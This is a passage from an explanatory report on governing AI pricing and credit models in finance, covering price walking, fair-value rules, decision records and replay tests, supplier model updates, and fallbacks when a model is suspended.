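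The remaining test is to predict the vulnerability flag from the pricing inputs alone. Suppose 500 of 10,000 customers have a flag, and analysts train a small model to pick out the 1,000 customers most likely to have one. Choosing 1,000 customers at random would find about 50 of the 500. If the model finds 250, the pricing inputs contain a lot of information about who is vulnerable, perhaps through proxies nobody had thought of. The test doesn't show whether the pricing model uses this information or charges vulnerable customers more because of it.

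Prediction also works only if the flags are reasonably complete. The FCA found that some payments firms had identified few or no vulnerable customers, as Legal 500 reports. At a firm like that, both this test and the margin comparison could miss a problem because the firm hadn't recorded which customers were vulnerable.

### Britain's ban on price walking

For years, some British insurers treated customers the way the optimiser treats Brian. In a 2018 review of home insurance, the FCA found that firms earned different margins from customers who had the same risk and cost the same to serve. A year later it concluded that insurers were using complex and opaque methods to identify customers who were likely to renew, because they could earn more from them. Raising a loyal customer's price each year became known as price walking.

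About 6 million policyholders paid high premiums in 2018, and they would have saved £1.2 billion, or £200 each, by paying the average for their policy, according to Mondaq (2019). One in three consumers who paid high prices showed at least one characteristic of vulnerability. That share alone doesn't show that insurers charged vulnerable people more. If half of all adults show such a characteristic, vulnerable people would be underrepresented among those who paid high prices. However, the two figures may be based on different definitions, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

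Since 1 January 2022, insurers have not been allowed to quote a renewing home or motor customer more than the equivalent price for a new one. They must also make it easy to cancel automatic renewal, send the FCA regular pricing data and attest that they are complying. The rule is practical because nobody has to decide who is vulnerable, so Brian gets the new customer's price whether he is grieving or content. But the rule doesn't by itself stop an insurer from charging both new and renewing customers more if they seem unlikely to compare quotes.

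Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, compared prices before and after the change. Before it, renewing home insurance customers paid an average of £95.38 more than new customers. Afterwards, they paid £49.17 more. FCA supervisors investigated individual firms whose data still suggested price discrimination, and generally concluded that the firms could explain the pattern or had broken the rule through technical pricing errors. An insurer can therefore resume price walking by accident.

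In motor insurance, a successful rule should widen the gap between what new and renewing customers pay, because renewing drivers are a lower risk. New customers had paid £20.76 more than renewing ones, and this difference rose to £109.19.

Those averages also reflect several years of inflation, so the researchers estimated what prices would have been without the rule. They found that the rule had lowered motor premiums by £6.63 per policy. Over ten years, that would save customers about £1.6 billion, with a plausible range of £163 million to £3 billion. The FCA had forecast £2.5 billion. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices. The evidence on quality was mixed, because limits on cover were higher but so were compulsory excesses (the part of a claim that the customer pays) in motor insurance.

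The researchers were assessing the policy of their own employer, the FCA, although an outside academic reviewed the work. The headline results also compare customers by how long they had stayed with their insurer, which is a poor guide to vulnerability. The evaluation is decent evidence that a regulator can reduce price walking without raising motor premiums overall, but it doesn't establish how much vulnerable customers gained.

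### Fair value and the FCA's October examples

For other products, the main British rule is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This includes fair value, which means a price that is reasonable compared with the benefits. The FCA's *Price and Value Outcome* (2024, updated July 2026) allows firms to charge groups of customers different prices if each group gets fair value. Firms must not rely on customers' inertia or behavioural biases to maintain the differences. On a plain reading, that rules out charging Brian £60 more because he won't look elsewhere.

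The Duty sets no maximum margin. If an assessment shows that customers may be getting poor value, the firm must act promptly, with defined steps and a timeline. The FCA doesn't specify whether the firm should suspend the price while it does so, and some firms respond mainly by improving their explanations. In October 2026 the FCA reported on 81 firms selling contracts for difference, a risky way to bet on market prices. According to Legal 500, most had made or planned changes after earlier criticism, but only 12% had changed any charge.

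The AI examples mentioned earlier, in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), also cover vulnerability. In one good example, reported by The Paypers, a firm kept a live list of vulnerability signals that its chatbot used to flag people who might need help from a human adviser. Using the signals for support is worth keeping, but the firm should make sure that the flag never reaches a profile that supplies inputs to the pricing model.

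Excluding vulnerable consumers by default was among the poor practices. A firm investigating a pricing fault could easily do this if it panicked and refused to quote for anyone flagged as vulnerable. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) adds that the FCA warned against relying too heavily on language models to spot vulnerability without testing and safeguards. If a model flags the wrong people, the firm will offer them support they don't need, miss others who do need it, and draw the wrong conclusions from any comparison of margins.

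On 29 October the FCA published findings on fair value in consumer finance. Stronger firms compared outcomes between groups of customers, split by vulnerability, credit risk and other factors, instead of just counting who was vulnerable. The FCA also wants firms to decide what data to monitor and what result should make them intervene. A firm could meet both expectations by comparing margins between these groups every month and recording how large a gap would make it pause AI-driven pricing. Like the AI examples, the findings create no new requirements.

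### American limits and disclosure laws

American insurance regulators have restricted price optimisation more directly. State laws generally prohibit premiums that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. In a 2015 white paper, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, advised that customers with the same risk should pay the same premium. It said insurers should not vary premiums based on factors such as how sensitive customers are to price or how likely they are to shop around or complain. Around 20 states, including Maryland and California, have issued notices restricting price optimisation.

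Under rules like these, a regulator could object to Brian's price without showing that he was vulnerable. But the white paper is only advice, and states define price optimisation differently. Insurance rules don't cover loans or credit cards, so an American lender can generally charge more to customers who seem unlikely to compare rates, as long as it doesn't break fair-lending law or deceive them.

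Other laws rely on disclosure. Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has set a price using their personal data. The law exempts insurers and financial institutions that fall under federal financial privacy law, so it doesn't cover most of the firms discussed here. The EU's revised consumer credit directive requires lenders to tell customers when a personalised offer comes from automated processing of their data.

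Disclosure may help Anna, who can use the warning as a reason to get another quote. It is less likely to help Brian, whose price is high because he doesn't get other quotes.

### The selective halt

When a firm finds that vulnerability is raising its margins, it can remove the signal's effect on price without stopping sales or suspending the whole pricing model. In the example, the insurer would take the acceptance model out of the calculation and charge expected cost plus a standard 20% margin. Brian's price would fall to £360, and the insurer's expected margin from him would fall from £106 to £57. A lender could do the same by charging everyone in a risk band the same rate. Either firm would need to test its standard prices beforehand.

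The halt should apply to all customers, whether or not the firm has flagged them as vulnerable. Many vulnerable people have never told the firm about their circumstances, and nobody should have to disclose an illness to get a fair price. The halt should also cover renewal offers that the firm has already sent. If Brian's policy renews automatically next week, changing the model today won't help him unless someone corrects his letter and the payment that follows.

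The firm should block the pricing system's access to the record of a customer's vulnerability but let support staff and a small monitoring team keep theirs, so that support continues as before. Deleting the record from the customer profile would be simpler, but the collections team might then start phoning Brian again, and analysts couldn't compare margins.

Refunding any overcharge later is worthwhile, but it doesn't fully make up for leaving the price alone. A customer who is short of money has to find the extra £60 now, and some customers will have moved, closed their accounts or died before the firm finishes its investigation.

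### When one price for everyone does harm

The best objection to removing personal prices is that some vulnerable people benefit from them. Someone on a very low income may compare every quote because she has to, and the optimiser gives her Anna's price. If the insurer replaces personal prices with a single one, she may pay more.

The worked example shows how this could happen. If the insurer had to charge Anna and Brian the same price, and chose the most profitable of the three, it would pick £420, where its expected margin would be about £130, compared with £93 at £360. Anna would pay £60 more or leave, and Brian would gain nothing. The insurer would choose £360 only if it had at least five customers like Anna for each one like Brian.

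Evidence from Britain gives this objection some support. The FCA warned in its market study that regular switchers could end up worse off, and Chan and colleagues found that new motor customers paid £111.14 more on average after the rule took effect, while renewing customers paid £22.71 more. Inflation may explain much of the increase. Average motor premiums were still lower than they would have been without the rule, but people who switch every year could still have paid more, and some of them are vulnerable.

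A cap avoids much of the problem while the halt lasts. The insurer charges each customer the lower of the personal price and the cap, so Brian's price falls to £360 and Anna's stays the same. The firm bears the cost, which gives it a reason to finish the investigation. It probably couldn't do this permanently without raising its lowest prices to make up the lost margin, so it should work out who would pay more before adopting a lasting change.

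A cap on margin also does not remove price differences that reflect expected cost. If a widow's lower income makes her a greater credit risk, she will still pay a higher rate. A lender that wants to charge her less has to absorb the cost or spread it over its other borrowers, some of whom are no better off than she is.

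## What if the firm cannot reconstruct a past decision?

Reconstructing a decision means showing what happened, including which data the system used, which model version scored that data and which rule turned the score into a refusal. This is different from explaining why the system reached that result. The Jersey Financial Services Commission calls the first auditability and the second explainability, and a firm can have one without the other.

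Suppose the lender refuses the woman who asked for $8,000. It may have kept all its records and be able to rerun her application and get the same 13% risk each time, but have nobody who can say which of the model's 400 inputs pushed her over the limit. Another lender might accurately tell her that it refused her because her debts were too high for her income, then overwrite the income figure the next month. If she later says the figure was wrong, that lender can't check.

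An explanation can also fail because the firm has replaced the model. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, trained a simple credit model on 5,808 records, then refreshed it with 7,745, keeping the same code and cut-offs. The two versions ranked borrowers equally well but gave different outcomes for 23 of 1,937 applicants who were not in the training data for either. One applicant scored 0.558 under the old version, just above the refusal mark of 0.55, and 0.549 under the new one, which would have referred the case instead. If a lender had kept only the new version, it would have to work out reasons for the refusal from a model that would not have refused the applicant.

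Because the old version was still available, Han could test the stated reasons for the refusal. Changing each of three inputs in turn brought the score below the cutoff, which was consistent with those reasons. A firm that can reconstruct a decision can therefore check an explanation for it, though reconstruction doesn't automatically provide one.

### Why missing records matter when the decisions were good

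A lender without records can't check a disputed decision, even if the decision was sound. It also can't tell how many customers a fault affected, or which ones.

Suppose one of the lender's five servers reads yearly incomes as monthly ones for a week. If the lender records the server and code version for each decision, it can pick out the 1,400 applications that server handled. Otherwise all 7,000 applications from that week are suspect, and the lender may compensate unaffected applicants or miss some of those it harmed. It will also struggle to defend a narrow pause, because it can't show that the fault was confined to one server.

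### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the leading European case, a mobile operator refused an Austrian woman a phone contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that indicated very good credit and said it had weighted certain data about her equally. According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false.

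The EU court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one the company had disclosed, the company would also have to explain the difference.

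A firm that wants to protect trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The ruling went against an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases.

The judgment doesn't require firms to keep old models. But a firm that has lost the version it used will find it hard to say what procedure it applied, let alone how different data would have changed the result. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose much more, including the formula and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her score. The EU court did not make those disclosures a minimum requirement.

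### American reasons and records

American lenders must either give refused applicants the main reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. This duty is narrower than the European one, and closer to reconstructing the decision than to explaining it.

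The reasons a lender must give for a refusal also depend on how it decided the application. If it refused on the model's score alone, the reasons must come from the factors the model scored. If it refused under an automatic rule, it must name that rule's factor. If the score fell in the middle band and an underwriter then refused, the reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's review. A lender that hasn't stored its cut-offs and its underwriters' decisions can't later prove that it gave the right reasons.

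The CFPB withdrew a circular on credit refusals by complex algorithms in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. Lenders must still give accurate reasons for a refusal, because Regulation B and its commentary require them. The law firm Krieg DeVault notes that a lender can't excuse a breach by saying its technology is too complicated to understand. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect in July 2026, and none of them concerns refusal notices or record-keeping.

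The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the other information they used, the notice and the stated reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant, or longer if they know they are under investigation. It doesn't mention the model version, settings or cut-offs, so a lender can follow the rule and still be unable to rerun any of its decisions. On a three-year loan, the lender could also discard the file with almost a year of payments left.

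From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require credit models to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and banks must keep theirs with the documents that financial law already requires. The Act states the logs' purposes, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system, but doesn't list what a credit log must contain. A firm could probably comply and still lack something it needs to rerun a past decision.

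### What the decision record should contain

The lender should store all of the following when it makes the decision. A link to the customer's profile is not enough, because the profile will change.

| Item | In the $8,000 application | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | That day's bureau file and bank transactions | The rerun uses newer data |
| Derived features | Debt-to-income ratio of 25% | Nobody can tell a data error from a calculation error |
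| Model and code version | The exact files, in a form that still runs | A later version may decide differently |
| Settings | Default values for missing data | The rerun may fill gaps differently |
| Thresholds and rules | Cut-offs of 6% and 12%; proof of identity | The score doesn't determine the outcome |
| Overrides | Who changed the decision, and why | The rerun gives the model's answer, not the customer's |
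| Notice | Its wording and the time it went out | Nobody can compare the stated reasons with the real ones |

Firms also need to organise these files. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test on 44 records from AI agents that develop trading strategies (an agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a series of steps). An AI auditor with a limited number of lookups replayed all 44 when the files were arranged by stage and linked to each other, but none when the same files were unarranged. The test covered trading, not lending, and a patient human might have done better, but an examiner with a deadline would face much the same problem.

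The records needed to reconstruct a decision contain bank transactions and perhaps health data, and data protection law requires firms to delete personal data they no longer need. A sensible compromise is to set a retention period that covers likely complaints, restrict access, and keep the records out of marketing and pricing systems.

### Language models need a longer record

If a language model reads the applicant's bank statements or recommends an outcome, the lender must also store the full prompt, any documents the system retrieved, the results from other software it used, and the provider's model version. Ordinary logs are rarely enough. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that in a live deployment at a regulated financial firm, no agent framework alone produced a record that could support the reasons US lenders must give when they refuse credit. Engineers had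 to record the messages between agents, because those showed which document each factor came from.

Even with a complete record, a firm may not get the same answer twice from a language model. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is and usually picks among the likely ones at random. Engineers can often reduce the randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model take the most likely word. But computers round long decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A hosted service processes many customers' requests together, and the mix can affect that order. If two words are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word.

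Han found examples of a model giving different answers to the same case in tests on 32 invented financial cases. A small model running on a local computer at temperature zero gave its usual answer in all 320 runs. A hosted model with the same temperature setting and a fixed release date gave a different answer in one of 320 runs. Another hosted model, which offered no temperature control, did so in one of 960 runs, changing a clear credit approval to a referral. Han acknowledges that these changes are too few to estimate a rate.

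The answer can also stay the same while the steps change. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), an agent checked the same trade record, which had a negative price, in three runs and quarantined it each time. It called the tool for alerting a person only in the first run. A firm that compared only the final decisions would have missed the difference.

In practice, the lender can remedy this by storing the language model's output and treating it as an input to later steps. If the model read the applicant's income as $3,600, the lender can rerun the score and rules using that figure. It still can't use the stored output to test what the model would have produced from different data.

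### The replay test

A lender can test whether its records are good enough by trying to reconstruct past decisions from them. An auditor from outside the model's team draws 300 past decisions at random, reruns each one on an isolated copy of the system, and compares the features, score, outcome and reasons with the originals. A case with a missing record counts as a mismatch, because excluding it could improve the lender's result.

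Suppose all 300 match. If 1% of all the lender's decisions would fail to match, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%

The lender can therefore be 95% confident that its mismatch rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean replays gives this upper bound approximately. One mismatch in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. To lower it to 0.1%, the lender would need about 3,000 clean replays.

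At 1,000 applications a day, a 1% mismatch rate is 3,650 decisions a year. The bound is looser for subsets of the sample. If the lender used five model versions in the year and drew 60 decisions from each, a clean result would bound the mismatch rate for any one version at about 5%. If a badly recorded rule affects one application in 1,000, a random sample of 300 will miss it about three times in four, so the auditor should add cases from rare routes and report them separately.

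Comparing scores as well as outcomes makes the test much more sensitive. In Han's credit experiment, the wrong version changed only 1.2% of outcomes, all for applicants close to a cut-off. But it would have shifted most scores slightly, so an auditor checking scores would probably notice the difference on the first case.

Reproducing past decisions exactly doesn't show that they were good. In another of Han's tests, a small language model at temperature zero reproduced its own record perfectly on 32 real credit applications. It had approved all of them, including 12 that his original credit model refused.

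### When a supplier changes the model

A lender with perfect records may still be unable to rerun a past decision if the supplier has replaced or withdrawn the model. This should be a separate trigger for a pause. A supplier that changes a model without warning has in effect put an untested model into use, which the common advice on fallbacks is meant to prevent.

Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that third parties supplied 53% of the high-materiality AI systems at 196 British financial firms. It also reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems developed in-house, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an industry forum discussed how little control firms may have over suppliers' updates, which often come at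 short notice. These are the members' views, not the Bank's policy.

Han ran the same 32 invented cases through four releases of one commercial model over 185 days. The first two releases gave the same usual answer to each case. After that, the usual answer changed in about three of the 32 cases, always towards more caution, and the affected cases differed between the third and fourth releases. The provider had also stopped accepting the temperature setting, so a firm that had relied on it could no longer repeat its old runs. But all four releases were openly dated, so the experiment doesn't show that any provider secretly altered a fixed version.

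A lender can look for unannounced changes to a supplier's model by sending it the same test applications every day. It should first run the set several times to learn how much the answers normally vary. The set should also be fairly large, because if an update changes 1% of decisions, a lender will catch it only about a quarter of the time with 32 applications, but about 95% of the time with 300.

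A contract can require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep old versions of the model available for as long as customers may complain. Most small lenders lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large AI company. They can instead use the supplier's model for a narrower task, such as reading documents, and leave the decision to rules they control. Alternatively, they can run a model on their own computers.

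### Stop everything, or only serious new decisions?

Suppose a replay test shows that the lender can't reconstruct decisions by the current version. One argument for stopping that version altogether is that the lender can no longer check it, and each new decision adds to the number it can't reconstruct. The lender also chooses which decisions count as serious, and it has a financial reason to classify profitable ones as harmless. A $6 monthly overcharge looks minor on a single account but becomes serious when it affects thousands.

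One argument against pausing is that failing to reconstruct a decision points to a problem with the records, but is little evidence of whether the decision was right. Stopping the model won't recover the missing records, and underwriters may record even less than the model did. Some services also can't be stopped safely. Members of the Bank of England forum worried that a kill switch for a faulty system could also block payments.

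The narrower stop is usually better. The lender should stop using the version to refuse applications, grant loans, change limits or set personal prices until it can record those decisions fully. That may take an hour if someone just switched off the logging. Marketing can continue for a fixed period, and fraud blocking should continue while engineers restore the records. But if there is separate evidence of a fault, such as a run of similar complaints, the lender should stop every decision the fault could have affected, because it can't show which ones were unaffected.

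A lender can't pause decisions it has already made, so these need different treatment. It shouldn't cancel existing loans just because its own records are poor. When a customer disputes an old refusal that the lender can't reconstruct, an underwriter should collect new documents and decide the application again, without presuming that the refusal was right.

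## What should take over from the suspended model?

When a lender suspends its credit model, it still needs a way to decide the applications that keep arriving. Duffus and May (2026) argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that a kill switch exists only in theory if managers won't use it because the business would stop with the model. They suggest manual processing, fallback rules, a reduced service or another system, but don't say which option suits which fault.

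Wolters Kluwer surveyed 230 American banking professionals. About 72% named either kill-switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. That figure is only a rough sign of how many banks lack a fallback, because it combines two subjects and Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks.

### Six candidates

A fallback needs to be independent of the fault, so that whatever broke the model can't also spoil the fallback's decisions. It also needs recent testing on the firm's own customers, enough capacity for the day's cases, and a legal basis. The fallback will make mistakes too, so decisions the firm can undo are safer than ones it can't.

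| Fallback | Independent of the fault? | Tested on current customers? | Capacity | Legal problems | Can the firm undo its decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model without the faulty input | Yes for a bad feed; no for drift | Only if the firm built this version beforehand | Full | Reasons for refusal must come from the remaining inputs | As with the main model |
| Previous version | Yes for a bad update; no for a bad feed | Perhaps on last year's customers | Full | May use an input the firm has since had to drop | As with the main model |
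| Scorecard or rule set | Often, if it needs few inputs | Varies; easy to neglect | Full | Still an automated decision, and can discriminate | As with the main model; smaller loans limit the damage |
| Standard price or offer | Yes for faults in personalisation | Easy to test | Full | Few, if the price is fair | Usually, by refund |
| Manual review | Only if reviewers have their own evidence | Firms rarely measure it | Low | Reviewers can discriminate too | As with the main model |
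| Deferring the decision | Yes | Not needed | Full until deadlines arrive | Time limits for notifying applicants | Yes, but the customer may have lost the purchase |

When an input is faulty, the lender needs a version of the model trained without it. A model trained on 400 inputs can't simply run on 399, and filling the gap with a typical value caused the trouble with the income feed described earlier. A lender that buys data from five suppliers could prepare five reduced models, each trained without one supplier's data. It would need another ten to cover every case in which two suppliers fail at once, so most lenders would do better to have a single scorecard for those cases.

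The previous version is the natural choice after a bad software release. When Equifax's new code miscalculated credit scores, restoring the old code would have stopped the error, although it would not have corrected the scores already sold. An older version is much less useful if customers have changed, because it is probably more out of date than the current one. The firm should also check why it replaced that version. Earnest's settlement, for example, prohibits it from returning to a model that used the Cohort Default Rate.

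A standard price can replace a personalized one while sales continue, as in the selective halt for vulnerable customers, but lenders still need another way to decide who should get a loan. Firms can defer marketing offers and automatic savings transfers. They can defer loan decisions for a day or two at most, because most of the harm from a delay falls on the applicants least able to wait.

### The case against an untested replacement

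Suppose a lender's model fails, and the same day a supplier offers a newer one that scores well on the supplier's own data. The lender doesn't know what mistakes the new model makes on its customers. It can run yesterday's applications through the model to see how many it approves, but it won't know for months whether the model approved the right people.

The new model may also share the fault. If the old model was wrongly refusing 100 people a day because of a frozen income feed, a replacement that uses the same feed will probably refuse many of the same people. Staff who have just changed the model might stop looking for the cause. Two models trained on the same misleading repayment records, such as those affected by payment deferrals during the pandemic, can make the same mistake even if they come from different companies.

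Haste makes both problems worse because the staff who would test the replacement are busy dealing with the failure. They are most likely to skip slow checks, such as comparing approval rates between groups or confirming that refusal notices state the right reasons. If the replacement also goes wrong, the lender has to diagnose two faults and trace the customers affected by each.

This is a good argument against using an untested model, but it applies just as well to rules that a manager writes in an afternoon. Those rules also have unknown errors, and they may use the same frozen feed. A prohibited input or an absurd cut-off is easier to spot in a rule because people can read it, but they can't tell from reading it how many good borrowers it will refuse.

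### Simplex: keeping a simple controller ready

Engineers have a well-known design for this problem called Simplex, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper as "using simplicity to control complexity". It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one while gaining the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with a program that sorts a list. Engineers have a slow sorting method that they have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. The system tries the fast method first, but prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any items. It then checks that the list is in order, which takes much less work than sorting it. If the list is out of order or the fast method runs out of time, the slow method sorts the items instead. The result is correct whatever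 the fast method does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the sorting in place of the fast method.

Aircraft control commands are harder to check, because there may be no quick way to tell whether one is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the aircraft would remain stable after carrying out the command. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without confirming that they are correct.

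Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Airlines had flown with those laws for more than 25 years, so engineers understood them well. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Otherwise, the secondary controller might take over an aircraft it can't stabilise.

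A lender can adopt that rule by limiting its model to decisions that the fallback could take over. Suppose it has tested its fallback rules on loans up to $15,000, and the model starts offering loans of $50,000. If the model then fails, the lender has no tested way to decide on the larger loans. It should extend the fallback to larger loans before the model starts offering them, or plan to defer those applications.

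Sha also requires that the simple part be protected from faults in the complex part and able to act in time. A fallback that runs on the same server and reads the same income feed as the suspended model isn't protected from its faults. A team of underwriters can't act in time on fraud blocks, which have to take effect in under a second.

The analogy has limits. Engineers can prove that a sorting program always works, but a lender can only test a scorecard on past customers and hope that new ones behave similarly. The lender also can't check that each loan decision is correct before making the loan. It can check whether repayments would exceed, say, 40% of the applicant's income, but that check will be wrong if the income figure is wrong.

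A second complex model from a different supplier isn't enough to make the system reliable in Sha's sense. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, Foo reports that Sha found splitting resources between different versions could improve or reduce reliability. A simple, reliable core for the critical functions mattered most.

### Visa moved from rules to a model

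Visa's experience is the best evidence that simple rules are not always the right fallback. When a bank's systems go down, Visa can approve or decline card payments on the bank's behalf, which it calls stand-in processing. For years it used fixed rules that the banks set in advance. These rules treated every account in a card portfolio alike, whatever the customer's history.

The rules were very cautious. Visa's *Smarter STIP* reports that they approved 67% of payments, while the banks, when available, approved 93%. In January 2019, the stand-in system approved only 49% of payments during a three-hour outage at a large Latin American bank. The next month, a Canadian processor lost its connection for eight hours, and the system declined all 600,000 payments.

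In October 2020 Visa launched a neural network that predicts what a bank would have decided. The company trained it on billions of transactions from six months of ordinary business, because outages alone supplied too little data. It then tested the model over six consecutive months and found that its performance held steady and that its approval rate was, on average, within about one percentage point of the banks' own.

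Visa says the model matches the banks' decisions more than 95% of the time, but a system that approved every payment would match them 93% of the time, because banks approve 93% of payments. Suppose the banks would approve 930 of 1,000 payments and decline 70, and the model has the same approval rate but disagrees with them on 50. It would then decline 25 payments that the banks would approve, and approve 25 of the 70 that they would decline, which is more than a third. The fixed rules approved only 670 of 1,000, so they declined at least 260 payments that the banks would have approved. These figures may come from different samples, but the model is probably much better than the rules for customers at the till.

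The harm from payments that should not have gone through is less clear. In one real outage at a European bank, approvals rose by more than 30% for payments without the card present and by 20% for face-to-face payments. Visa presents these increases as evidence of success, but they are an improvement only if few of the extra payments were fraudulent or pushed customers over their limits. The 95% figure comes from an offline simulation, in which staff ran the model on payments from the last quarter of 2019 and compared its answers with the banks' decisions (Visa, 2020).

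Visa's case supports testing a learned fallback before an emergency, but not bringing in a new model after one. It also concerns a bank that is unreachable rather than one that is making bad decisions. A model that copies the bank's decisions is a good substitute during an outage, but if the bank's model is biased, an accurate copy will be biased too. Visa designed its system to keep learning from new transactions, so it might also copy a fault that develops slowly.

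The old stand-in rules weren't validated rule sets in the sense used here. They ignored individual customers' histories, and a rule that declines everyone for eight hours can't have been tested much against what customers needed. The common advice would be better if it specified a fallback that the firm has tested and that doesn't share the suspended model's fault. A scorecard will often be the cheapest option, particularly for loans, but a second model that has run in shadow for six months is better than rules that nobody has checked since 2019.

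### How much accuracy does a scorecard give up?

A simple rule is often too blunt. A lender that refuses everyone whose debt payments exceed 35% of income will refuse an applicant at 36% who hasn't missed a payment in ten years. A scorecard instead adds up points for several factors. It might give 30 points for debt payments under 20% of income, 15 for 20–35% and none above that, plus up to 40 for a clean repayment record. The applicant's repayment record can then make up for the high debt payments, and an underwriter can still check the total by hand.

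Analysts usually set a scorecard's points using logistic regression, an older statistical method that weighs each factor separately. In 2015 Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 prediction methods on eight sets of retail credit data. Several newer methods predicted default better than logistic regression, including random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. That benchmark is now old, and an average across other lenders' data is a poor guide to how well one lender's scorecard will perform.

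The usual measure of ranking is the chance that the model rates a borrower who will default as riskier than one who will repay. Suppose the lender's full model scores 0.78 and its scorecard 0.75. Out of 100 such pairs of borrowers, the model would rank about 78 correctly and the scorecard about 75. That loss of accuracy matters if the lender uses the scorecard for years, but it may be acceptable for a week.

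But a suspended model is no longer performing at its best. In the study of American loans described earlier, a model that was never updated trailed one retrained every year by about five points, though age may not explain the whole difference. That is more than the three-point gap assumed here. If the lender's full model has slipped from 0.78 to 0.72, a recently updated scorecard at 0.75 would be the better choice.

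Even a fallback scorecard that ranks applicants well will approve too many who can't repay if defaults have doubled since analysts set its cut-offs. The lender should therefore review the cut-offs regularly, even when the scorecard isn't in use.

### Are people better than the model?

In 2013 one of the ten largest American car lenders began using an automated underwriting system alongside its human underwriters. The lender assigned each application at random to the system or to a human, so any large difference in results must come from which of them made the decision. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) covers about 2 million of these applications, from 4,000 dealerships, and the 140,000 loans that resulted.

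| | Automated loans compared with human-underwritten loans |
|---|---|
| Profit | 2.7 percentage points higher (10.2% more) |
| Default rate | 1.6 percentage points lower (6.8% less) |
| Interest rate | 0.44 percentage points higher |

This is strong evidence, though it covers one lender with risky customers. The figures imply that nearly a quarter of the human-underwritten loans defaulted. The profit figure also measures the lender's gain, and some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more. A customer would benefit from the lower default rate but not from the higher price.

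Part of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. Dealers sent each application to several lenders, and the lender required an exception and a higher rate for loans above 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters approved unusually many risky loans just below that threshold, probably because they could offer a better rate there and win the business. Among loans near the threshold, automated ones had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years. A lender that moves its decisions to underwriters during a pause should therefore stop paying them by the number of loans they make.

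In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, loans underwritten by people performed about as well as the system's when they were simple and low-risk, but much worse as risk and complexity rose. This is a problem for the usual plan, in which rules decide the simple cases and underwriters get the rest.

However, the experiment compared people with a working model in ordinary times, and a pause happens when the model is failing or conditions are unusual. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied American car loans at the start of the pandemic. At two lenders, the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, the chance of an automated decision jumped once an applicant's credit score passed certain cutoffs, such as 720 at Nissan. Applicants just above and just below a cutoff are very similar, so comparing them is close to running a randomized experiment.

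Before the pandemic, she found no significant difference in defaults between automated and manual loans near these marks. After it began, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three years. Underwriters made smaller and shorter loans in that period, while automated lending changed little.

The direction of this result is plausible, but the size is hard to believe. Only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years, so an effect of 14.3 percentage points is about five times the overall rate. In her main estimates, passing a mark raised the chance of an automated decision by only about 8.5 percentage points. The method therefore multiplies any difference in defaults at the mark by about 12, along with any error in that difference. The result also applies only to applicants whose route depended on the mark.

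Her comparison between lenders gives a smaller figure. Defaults within three years rose by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that also used underwriters, with the increase concentrated among poorer borrowers and those with low credit scores. But these lenders differed in other ways, and automated loans became more expensive after the pandemic began, which could have caused some of the defaults. The paper is also unpublished and was written by a doctoral candidate, so it deserves less weight than the randomised experiment.

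Together, the studies suggest that underwriters are most useful when they know about a change in conditions that the model's data doesn't reflect. An underwriter who knows that airlines are laying off staff can ask a flight attendant about her job. When the fault is a broken data feed, an underwriter's judgement matters less, and a tested scorecard using payslips would probably do at least as well.

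### Manual review and discrimination

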